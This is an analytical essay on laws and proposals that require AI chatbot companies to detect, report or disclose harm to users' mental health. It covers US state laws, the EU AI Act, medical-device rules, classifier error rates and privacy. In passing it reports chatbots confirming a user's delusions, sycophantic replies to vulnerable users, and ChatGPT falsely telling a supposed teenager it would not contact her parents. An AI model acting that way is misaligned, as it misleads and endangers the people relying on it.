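SB 243 sets no fine for a missing report. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, people who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A missing report seems unlikely to cause such an injury, but state prosecutors could perhaps enforce the reporting requirement under California's general law on unfair competition.

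### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that makes companion chatbot operators assess the risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits. Newsom also signed SB 867, a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children, and two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405.

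From 1 July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to act when they find a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, an operator must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. An operator could therefore choose the helpline every time and never alert a parent beforehand. This is weaker than the requirement in Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reports that an operator will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

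An operator has a firmer duty once it knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed. It must then notify a parent, if practicable. It must also keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. Keeping these records would give a family in the Raines' position a better chance of finding the conversations intact.

But the trigger is badly worded. The duty applies only if the operator knows that the child died or self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". This could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, in which case a letter from the child's school might not trigger the duty. It could also mean that the conversations led to the harm. An operator that denied its chatbot had contributed could then deny that the duty applied, as it could under Virginia's SB 796.

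SB 1119 does not require operators to report incidents to any authority. Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must provide a way for outsiders to report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a public complaints channel by the start of 2028. The state will therefore hear about a death if someone complains, possibly months after the operator learned of it.

The state will learn more from the audits about companies' procedures than about children. Operators must have the first audit done by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the product is released later, and repeat it every two years. They must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and publish a shorter one within 90 days. The auditor describes the company's policies, its controls and any tests of whether its safeguards work. An auditor could find that the crisis protocol works as designed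 without reporting how many children had needed it.

Until 2032, the audit rule exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, presumably including those behind most companion apps. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an analysis of a May 2026 version of the bill, cites an estimate of more than 100 such apps in use worldwide. That version would have required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers, but the enacted law has no such provision.

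Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over failures in the crisis protocol and several other safeguards if the child suffered actual harm. They can't sue over the rule on keeping conversations, which only a prosecutor can enforce.

SB 1119 gives adults little protection. An operator that chooses not to determine its users' ages must apply most of the child protections to everyone, so a 24-year-old like Ruth might see the helpline button. But the duty to notify and keep records after serious harm covers only children.

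### Detection without disclosure

Other states mostly require companies to look for suicidal users but not to disclose what they find. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of New York, California and Hawaii, which are in force, with nine that take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence and eating disorders. Tobey and colleagues do not list delusions among these additions.

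These rules amount to a limited duty to monitor, so a company can't object that the law has never required it to do so. But a company could check each message, discard the result, and still comply with most of these laws, because the detection rule doesn't require it to study what it finds.

New York's law, the oldest of the twelve, has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from those that don't. The law doesn't require operators to tell the state how often they use their protocols for doing this.

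Oregon and Washington go further and, like California, require a yearly count of referrals. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) dates the enactment of Oregon's SB 1546 to 31 March 2026, a week after Washington's HB 2225. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* describes a requirement that companies post the number of referrals and details of the protocol on their own websites by 31 December each year. Washington also requires companies to publish the count themselves. The states therefore don't have to pay for an office to receive reports, but nobody is responsible for spotting implausible numbers.

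More states may have similar duties. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, February 2026) lists bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska as examples of public reporting on safety protocols and incidents. Hawaii and Nebraska later passed chatbot laws, while Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, the company must have a further intervention that draws on clinical best practice. A company could probably meet that rule with a better reply from the chatbot, without contacting anyone who knows the user.

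The laws also differ on which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship, but the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Nearly all exempt business tools and other narrow uses, and technology companies have lobbied to widen these exemptions, as NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports. Even a well-drafted law may go unenforced. JCOTS warns that attorneys general often have too few staff for the range of consumer problems they handle.

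### Incident reports for catastrophes

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents to a state authority, but these laws concern dangers other than mental-health harm. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, a set of slides from the law firm FKKS, describes both as covering developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have $500 million in revenue. Legislators had companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in mind.

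SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate incidents would not qualify, even if there were more than 50.

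The definition also includes a death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of the model or from theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A lawyer for a bereaved family might argue that a suicide resulted from loss of control, but that phrase poorly describes a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user, because it does roughly the same with everyone else. Psychosis would be even harder to include because it isn't a bodily injury.

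New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Legislators amended the act to bring its definitions close to California's, so it has the same gap.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only when they report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself. The Governor of California (2025) described the protection more broadly, as covering employees who disclose "significant health and safety risks" from frontier models. An engineer who knew that a model was making users manic would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

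### Federal bills and official demands

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed four bills. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, having passed the House. It would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors as non-human, suggest a break after three hours and provide crisis resources. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. According to JCOTS's summaries, none of the four bills would require companies to report harm to an authority.

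The SAFE BOTs Act would fund some of the missing research by directing the health secretary to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers. Depending on how courts read that clause, states could lose their referral counts, and the federal study would not cover adults.

Existing law lets federal officials demand information from chatbot developers. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions and what they did to limit harm to children and teenagers. Companies must answer these orders, which the FTC can issue to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

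These orders could reveal much of what the companies know, but only for the period and the questions the FTC chose. They do not require the companies to report future deaths. The findings can also take years to reach anyone outside the FTC. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A chatbot company might replace its main model several times in that long.

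The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 asked them to tell users directly if they had received harmful sycophantic or delusional replies, which is more than any state's law requires. Ruth would then have heard from the company that its chatbot had been confirming a false belief. The letter asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. It can't create a legal duty, so its force comes from the lawsuits that might follow. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had promoted ChatGPT in a way that led people to believe it had clinical expertise. Consumer law of this kind punishes companies for misleading people, and a company that publishes nothing about harm makes fewer statements that could mislead.

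### The European Union's serious-incident rules

The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to the duty that campaigners want. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a single death or serious harm to a person's health.

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The leading models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost certainly qualify. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then, such as GPT-4o. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer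 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to comply with Article 55. Companies that sign it agree to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was the cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to it.

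The code also suggests that companies look for incidents by reviewing news coverage, police reports and social media posts, and by making it easy for users and other businesses to report problems. This is a sort of monitoring that doesn't involve reading anyone's conversations. Companies doing this would have found the Raine case in the newspapers, but probably not Ruth's.

A reluctant company has some room to avoid reporting. If it disputes the cause in every case, as OpenAI does in the Raines' lawsuit, it might decide that it never has a reasonable suspicion. It could also argue that Article 55 is about systemic risk, since the code's example of harmful manipulation involves large populations or powerful decision-makers rather than a single user. That argument looks weak, because the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to a single person. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office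 to publish the reports, so outsiders can't easily tell how companies have interpreted the duty.

Smaller companies mostly fall outside Article 55. A company that builds a companion app on another firm's general-purpose model hasn't developed such a model itself, so the duty belongs to the other firm, which may never hear about the app's users.

The AI Act has a separate incident rule, Article 73, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or marks exams, but not chatbots for conversation or companionship, so the rule doesn't apply to most chatbots. Its start is also being delayed. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that negotiators reached political agreement in spring 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. The Commission had proposed moving the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028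 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 55 was not part of that delay.

### Why medical-device rules rarely apply

Makers of medical devices have had to report harm for decades, and software can be a medical device. In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline drops to five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. In the EU, manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. Britain adopted similar deadlines in June 2025, and reports there go to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, which also runs the Yellow Card scheme.

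These rules address two objections to a chatbot mandate. A manufacturer must report when its device may have contributed to harm, so nobody has to prove the cause first. Under the FDA's rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm, which makes it somewhat safer for a company to be candid.

General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside medical-device rules because those rules depend on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. An app sold to treat depression is a device, but a chatbot sold to answer questions is not, even if many people tell it about their depression. Regulators can look beyond the label to advertising and other evidence of intent, but a company's knowledge that customers use its product as a therapist is rarely enough by itself to make the product a device. US law also excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, so a "wellness"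 app that avoids any mention of illness can fall outside the rules too.

A developer that wants to avoid reporting therefore has a reason to insist that its chatbot is not a therapist. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws, besides the companion laws, that restrict chatbots from offering mental health care or claiming to provide it. These laws protect people from chatbots that pose as psychiatrists, but they also encourage the disclaimers that keep a product out of the device rules.

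From July 2027, SB 1119 requires operators in California to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless it was designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a device. A company that wants to offer therapy to Californian teenagers through a companion chatbot would therefore also have to follow the FDA's reporting rules.

### When an adult user is harmed

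The table sorts the main laws by duty. If a law creates none of the four duties, the second column gives its closest requirement.

| Law | Duty and trigger | Who must comply | Who receives the information | Start | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Aggregate report: yearly count of crisis referrals | Companion chatbot operators | Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | 1 July 2027 | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
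| California SB 1119 | Individual notification: a child's death or serious self-harm; before that, a helpline link can replace it | Operators that admit children | A parent | 1 July 2027 | Up to $15,000 per affected child |
| California SB 1119 | Independent audit every two years | The same operators, but only those with $500 million in revenue until 2032 | Attorney general and the public, in summary | By 1 January 2029 | Up to $15,000 per affected child |
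| New York companion law | Limited monitoring: detecting suicidal messages | AI companion operators | Nobody outside the company | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Oregon SB 1546, Washington HB 2225 | Aggregate report: yearly count of crisis referrals | Companion chatbot operators | The public | 2027 | Lawsuits, including by users |
| California SB 53 | Incident report: catastrophes and loss of control | Developers of the most powerful models | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
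| New York RAISE Act | Incident report: similar to SB 53 | Large developers of such models | A state AI office | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Incident report: a death or serious harm to health | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Incident report: a death or serious harm to health | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Up to December 2027 or August 2028, as proposed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
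| Medical-device rules (US, EU, UK) | Incident report: a death or serious injury | Makers of products intended as treatment | FDA, EU national authorities or MHRA | In force | Set by each country |

Suppose Ruth lives in California, and this week her sister sends the company the conversation and a letter from the hospital. The company now knows that an adult user came to serious harm, but no state or federal law appears to require it to tell a regulator or search for similar cases. Under the ordinary rules on evidence, it has to preserve the conversation only if it expects a lawsuit. If the company accepts that its product is a companion chatbot, it will include the crisis-line message in its count for 2026. The state will receive that count after July 2027, in a report that will not mention the six weeks in which the chatbot agreed with Ruth about her colleagues.

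If Ruth were 17 and this happened a year from now, the company might have to notify a parent and keep the conversation for three years. If she lived in Berlin and used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to report to the AI Office within 15 days if it thought its model was reasonably likely to have played a part. If she had been using an app sold as a treatment for insomnia, its maker might have to report to the FDA within 30 days.

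At present, the sister's letter is a customer complaint. The company may pass it to its safety team, which may find and fix the fault, or to its lawyers, who may advise staff to write down as little as possible. The sister can complain to the attorney general herself, but she can send only the parts of the conversation that Ruth has let her see.

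## Whether detection is accurate enough, and what it costs in privacy

If Ruth's sister had never written, the company could have learned about Ruth only by searching its conversations with her and a billion other people. Any such search makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what the company does about the people it flags.

### From a message to a decision

A company usually detects and responds to a user in crisis in four steps. First, a classifier scores the text, for example 0.83 out of 1 for suicidal intent. Second, software flags any text that scores above a threshold the company has chosen. Third, a staff member reads the conversation and judges whether the danger is real. Finally, the company acts, perhaps by showing a crisis-line number, emailing a parent, closing the account or calling the police. A crisis-line message has to appear within seconds, so the company normally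 shows it without human review.

A low threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people who aren't, such as novelists and nursing students. The Raines' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and only 23 with more than 90%. A company that looked only at scores above 90% would have ignored 354 of them. But 23 such messages from one boy are alarming, so it helps to count each user's flags as well as judge each message alone.

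Almost any classifier would give Ruth's last message a high score, but not her earlier remarks about her colleagues, at least if it scored them one at a time. OpenAI has developed short safety summaries that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next, which could help in cases like hers. In the company's own tests, they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes. A false note that Ruth had once planned suicide could affect later replies, and even a true one is a new record of something she may regret having said.

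### One flag in eight

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users and 0.15% of them are at risk of suicide, based on OpenAI's 2025 estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

people at risk = 1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500,000

correctly flagged = 1,500,000 × 0.95 = 1,425,000

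wrongly flagged = 998,500,000 × 0.01 = 9,985,000

share of flags that are right = 1,425,000 ÷ 11,410,000 ≈ 12.5%

Only about one flag in eight is right, and the classifier misses 75,000 people. So few flags are right because users who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. In a clinic where one patient in ten was at risk, about 91% of the same classifier's flags would be right. For the same reason, results from very ill users look better than a company could expect in ordinary traffic. Most of the messages that Moore and colleagues' software flagged as suicidal were suicidal, but the chat logs came from people with delusions.

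A single accuracy figure can be almost meaningless. The Raines' lawsuit cites OpenAI's claim that its software is up to 99.8% accurate at spotting messages about self-harm. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.85% of the billion users in this example. A classifier is better judged by the share of at-risk people it finds and the share of its flags that are correct.

Raising the threshold improves the second figure at the expense of the first. The rates in this table are also invented.

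| Threshold | Share of people at risk it finds | Share of others it wrongly flags | People missed | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 75,000 | 9,985,000 | 12% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 300,000 | 998,500 | 55% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 750,000 | 99,850 | 88% |

The low threshold is reasonable for a crisis-line message. Ten million people see a phone number they don't need, and most of them scroll past it. People who see the message too often may stop reading it, but that harm is small compared with the benefit to someone who calls.

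Even the high threshold is unacceptable for deciding when to call the police. Officers would visit about 100,000 people a week who were in no danger, and the classifier would still miss half of the people who were in danger. A mistaken visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and it may end in involuntary hospital admission. To keep mistaken visits to about 1,000 a week, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than one person in a million.

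A statistic can tolerate many more errors, because the company can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (1.141% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.15%

This works only if the company knows its false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were actually 1.1%, the same number of flags would imply about 437,000 people at risk instead of 1.5 million. A more reliable method is to have clinicians read a random 1,000 of the 11.4 million flagged cases. If they judge 125 to be genuine, the company can estimate that about 1.4 million of its flags are right, give or take about 230,000. It would still have to estimate how many at-risk people the classifier missed, for example by checking some cases that scored just below the threshold. Even so, clinicians could produce a usable total by reading a few thousand conversations, rather than the millions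 they would have to read to decide whom to call.

### The people who read the chats

Human review is supposed to remove the false alarms. Spending two minutes on each of the 11.4 million cases would take 380,000 hours a week, the work of about 9,500 full-time staff. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 90% of the genuine cases and 10% of the false ones, the company would still take action each week in the cases of about a million people who were in no danger.

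OpenAI appears to have far fewer reviewers than that. OpenAI says that when its software detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to "a small team" that can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who did this kind of work, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

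The reviewers' findings also depend on what the company has told them to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress. A company can therefore read many private conversations without learning anything about its users' mental health.

Staff also read chats for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Users have already lost some of the privacy that a monitoring law would threaten. But someone deciding whether to call Ruth's sister would also have to find out who Ruth is, which someone reading her chat to improve the model has no reason to do.

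### Alerts that did not reach parents

A mistaken alert to a parent does less harm than a mistaken police visit, since the parent can ask the child. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but said it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Common Sense Media's October 2026 test suggests that the system fails to alert parents more often than this policy implies.

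The group's Youth AI Safety Institute invented four teenagers for the part of the test that produced no alerts. Amara, 14, wanted a plan to end her life; Priya, 13, was cutting herself; and Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, had eating disorders. Testers played each one on several new accounts, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included an explicit disclosure.

OpenAI has objected that much of this testing ended too soon for alerts to work. It says accounts must first be linked for about three hours, a requirement it has since added to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that. The number of these accounts matters because getting no alerts from two would be much weaker evidence than getting none from ten.

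OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the accounts that testers used for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, they sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The linked parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, also produced two alerts. Both arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

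The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but four alerts are weak evidence. The two alerts sent after the launch covered different topics, self-harm and disordered eating, so the system may instead send one alert per topic and then pause.

Waiting for repeated signs would at least reduce false alarms. Wrongly flagging 1% of a million linked teenagers each week would produce 10,000 false alerts. The test measured only missed alerts, so it can't show whether OpenAI has struck the right balance between missed alerts and false ones. The institute compares ChatGPT unfavourably with mental health apps for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But a larger share of those apps' users are presumably at risk, so a larger share of their alerts would be correct.

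An accurate alert can also be harmful. In the testers' script, Amara lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. One of the test messages, evidently written as Amara, says that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counts the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in that position, an email to her father might have been the most dangerous thing OpenAI could do. California's SB 1119 makes an exception for such cases, but a company can apply it only if its system or staff detect the danger.

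Alerts also depend on OpenAI knowing that a user is a teenager. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed middle school and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks. The test may therefore have ended too soon, but a 13-year-old in a crisis could need help before two weeks have passed.

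The dispute over crisis-line messages shows how a total can mislead. In replies to 201 prompts that psychiatrists had said warranted a crisis resource, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both could be true if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to teenagers who didn't need them. It offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them warranted one. The yearly referral counts that California will collect would have the same flaw.

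The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the decline may not be due to the teenage version. The institute also did not calculate how well its raters agreed. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so its funding doesn't clearly bias it for or against ChatGPT.

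### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's system flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's ChatGPT conversations eight months before the shooting in February 2026. According to CIPPIC, the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

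About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, a law firm, represents Adam Raine's parents against OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, though OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral.

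The ban did not keep the killer off ChatGPT. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI later discovered a second account. Banned users learn that the company has noticed them, and if they open a new account, the company may no longer be able to connect what they write with what it already knew. A ban could be even worse for a suicidal user, because it would take away something they relied on without alerting anyone who could help.

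After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). It also said that it would refer the shooter's account to the police under its newer rules. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about when it changed those rules. If it had tightened them before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned.

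Solomon later said that OpenAI would do so, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Sam Altman also agreed to provide a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk users, and Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM.

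The Canadian government had by then threatened to legislate. Solomon complained that OpenAI's letter lacked a detailed plan, and he did not rule out changes to the law, according to Global News (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would step in if OpenAI did not make changes, as Geist reports. Neither threat included a standard for how dangerous a conversation would have to be before a company had to report it.

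That is the hardest part of such a law to write. The account was harder to judge in June 2025 than it looks in hindsight, because a reviewer would have compared it with other accounts describing violence, and presumably almost none of those users went on to attack anyone. Mass killers are also far rarer than suicidal people. Suppose 100 of a billion users were planning a massacre, and a classifier caught 95 of them while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, so roughly one flag in 1,000 would be right. OpenAI told Solomon that it would work on transparency about its reports to the police. To judge OpenAI's new threshold, the public would need to know how many users it reports and how often the police find a real threat.

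### A therapist's duty to warn

People who want companies to alert the police often compare the companies with therapists. In 1969, a student in California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other states have since adopted some version of this duty, while some allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

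The duty to warn is an exception to a much broader duty to keep what patients say confidential. A therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the start, so patients know what they risk by talking. When a therapist must break a confidence, professional rules favour revealing as little as possible, and a licensing board can punish a therapist who reveals too much. A therapist who hears something worrying can also ask follow-up questions, and usually knows the patient's history.

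Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot has few of these protections. The company's promises are in a privacy policy that it can write to suit its business. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that, by default, OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to train its models. In the institute's test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and had alerts turned on. A therapist who made the same promise in that situation would be misleading the patient about who might be told, which consent is supposed to cover.

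A therapist's duty to warn is an exception to a duty of confidentiality, and a legislature that gave chatbot companies only the duty to warn would leave users without that confidentiality. It could add protection by limiting what companies may do with conversations about mental health, and by requiring chatbots to explain who might see those conversations before a user confides anything. A company's judgment would still not be as good as a therapist's, because its reviewer could only read what Ruth had already typed and could not ask, as her therapist could, whether she had a plan and whether someone could stay with her that night.

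Suicide also differs from the Tarasoff case because the person in danger is the one whose privacy is at stake. Clinicians may break confidentiality to prevent a suicide, but they can often get the patient's agreement first. A chatbot could similarly ask Ruth whether it may contact her sister, or invite her to name a trusted contact when she signs up. This would cover fewer people than automatic alerts, but those it covered would have chosen who was told.

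### Counting people without exposing them

A company that only wants to know how many of its users are at risk can estimate the total from a random sample. If it sampled a million of its billion users, about 1,500 of them would be at risk, and chance would usually shift that number by no more than about 5%. The company would not have to examine anything the other 999 million had written.

Software can do most of the labelling. It removes names and contact details from each sampled conversation, assigns a category such as "possible suicidal planning", and gives staff only the totals. Companies already sort ordinary traffic in a similar way to learn how many people use a chatbot for tutoring or writing. Clinicians would still have to read some conversations to check the labels. The company could ask users for permission first, but people who agree may write differently from those who refuse.

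To protect people's privacy when it publishes the results, the company could leave out any group of fewer than, say, 100 people. Otherwise, if a report showed that one 24-year-old in a small town had signs of psychosis, Ruth's neighbours might guess who it was. But someone could get around this rule by subtraction. If one table showed 140 people in distress in a county and another showed 139 for the same county without one village, the village must have had one. Adding a small random number to each total prevents this. A change of ten either way makes little difference to a total of 1.5 million but is enough to hide one person. The company would also have to limit how often it answered the same question, because averaging many answers would cancel out the random changes.

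These methods work worst for the rarest and most serious events. Three deaths after a model update would go unreported under a minimum count of 100, although a regulator would badly want to know about them. Developers therefore need to report deaths separately and confidentially to an authority.

Even careful counting leaves private information in the company's hands. The original conversations stay on its servers, where a thief could steal them or a court could order their release. Labels add to the danger, because a list of accounts marked as suicidal is easier to misuse than millions of unsorted chats. A company could also later use a classifier built to count people in crisis to report them to the police or to choose which advertisements they see. A law could require companies to delete each label after counting it and forbid any other use, but then an auditor could not recheck the count.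 It might be better to let companies keep the sampled labels for a few months, without account names.

Encryption could protect privacy further. In a post about its court fight with *The New York Times*, OpenAI says it plans to encrypt messages so that nobody else can read them, "even OpenAI", while automated systems look for safety problems. It also says that a few vetted staff may review the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. These two statements are hard to reconcile, since a reviewer can't read a conversation that OpenAI can't open. If the classifier ran on the user's phone, the phone could send the company only an anonymous count. But then no one could check whether the classifier had been right, or go back through old conversations after doctors identified a new warning sign.

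## Whether reports would produce useful knowledge

Even an accurate and private count of users in distress is of little use unless someone can learn from it how to prevent further cases. Medicines regulators have collected reports of suspected harm since the 1960s, and several proposals for chatbots, including the one by Au Yeung and colleagues, draw on this approach. Such reports have helped regulators identify possible harms, but they have been a poor way to measure risk.

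### How a drug's side effects come to light

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, set up in 1964, collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. According to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, the regulator wants reports of serious reactions to established medicines. It wants reports of every suspected reaction to new medicines under extra monitoring, which have a black triangle on their leaflets. The scheme receives about 60,000 reports a year on average, according to Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

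In the United States, doctors and patients can report adverse events to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass the reports on to the agency. The FDA had more than 24 million reports by March 2022, according to De's FDA slides, *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. In March 2026 the agency launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, though Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties stayed the same.

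Software searches these databases for reactions that people report unusually often with one drug. Melamed, Parsi-Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, compared semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) with dulaglutide, a similar diabetes drug. Panic attacks appeared in 87 of 33,267 reports about semaglutide and 28 of 54,282 about dulaglutide. Dividing the reports that mention panic attacks by those that don't, for each drug, gives:

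reporting odds ratio = (87 ÷ 33,180) ÷ (28 ÷ 54,254) ≈ 5.1

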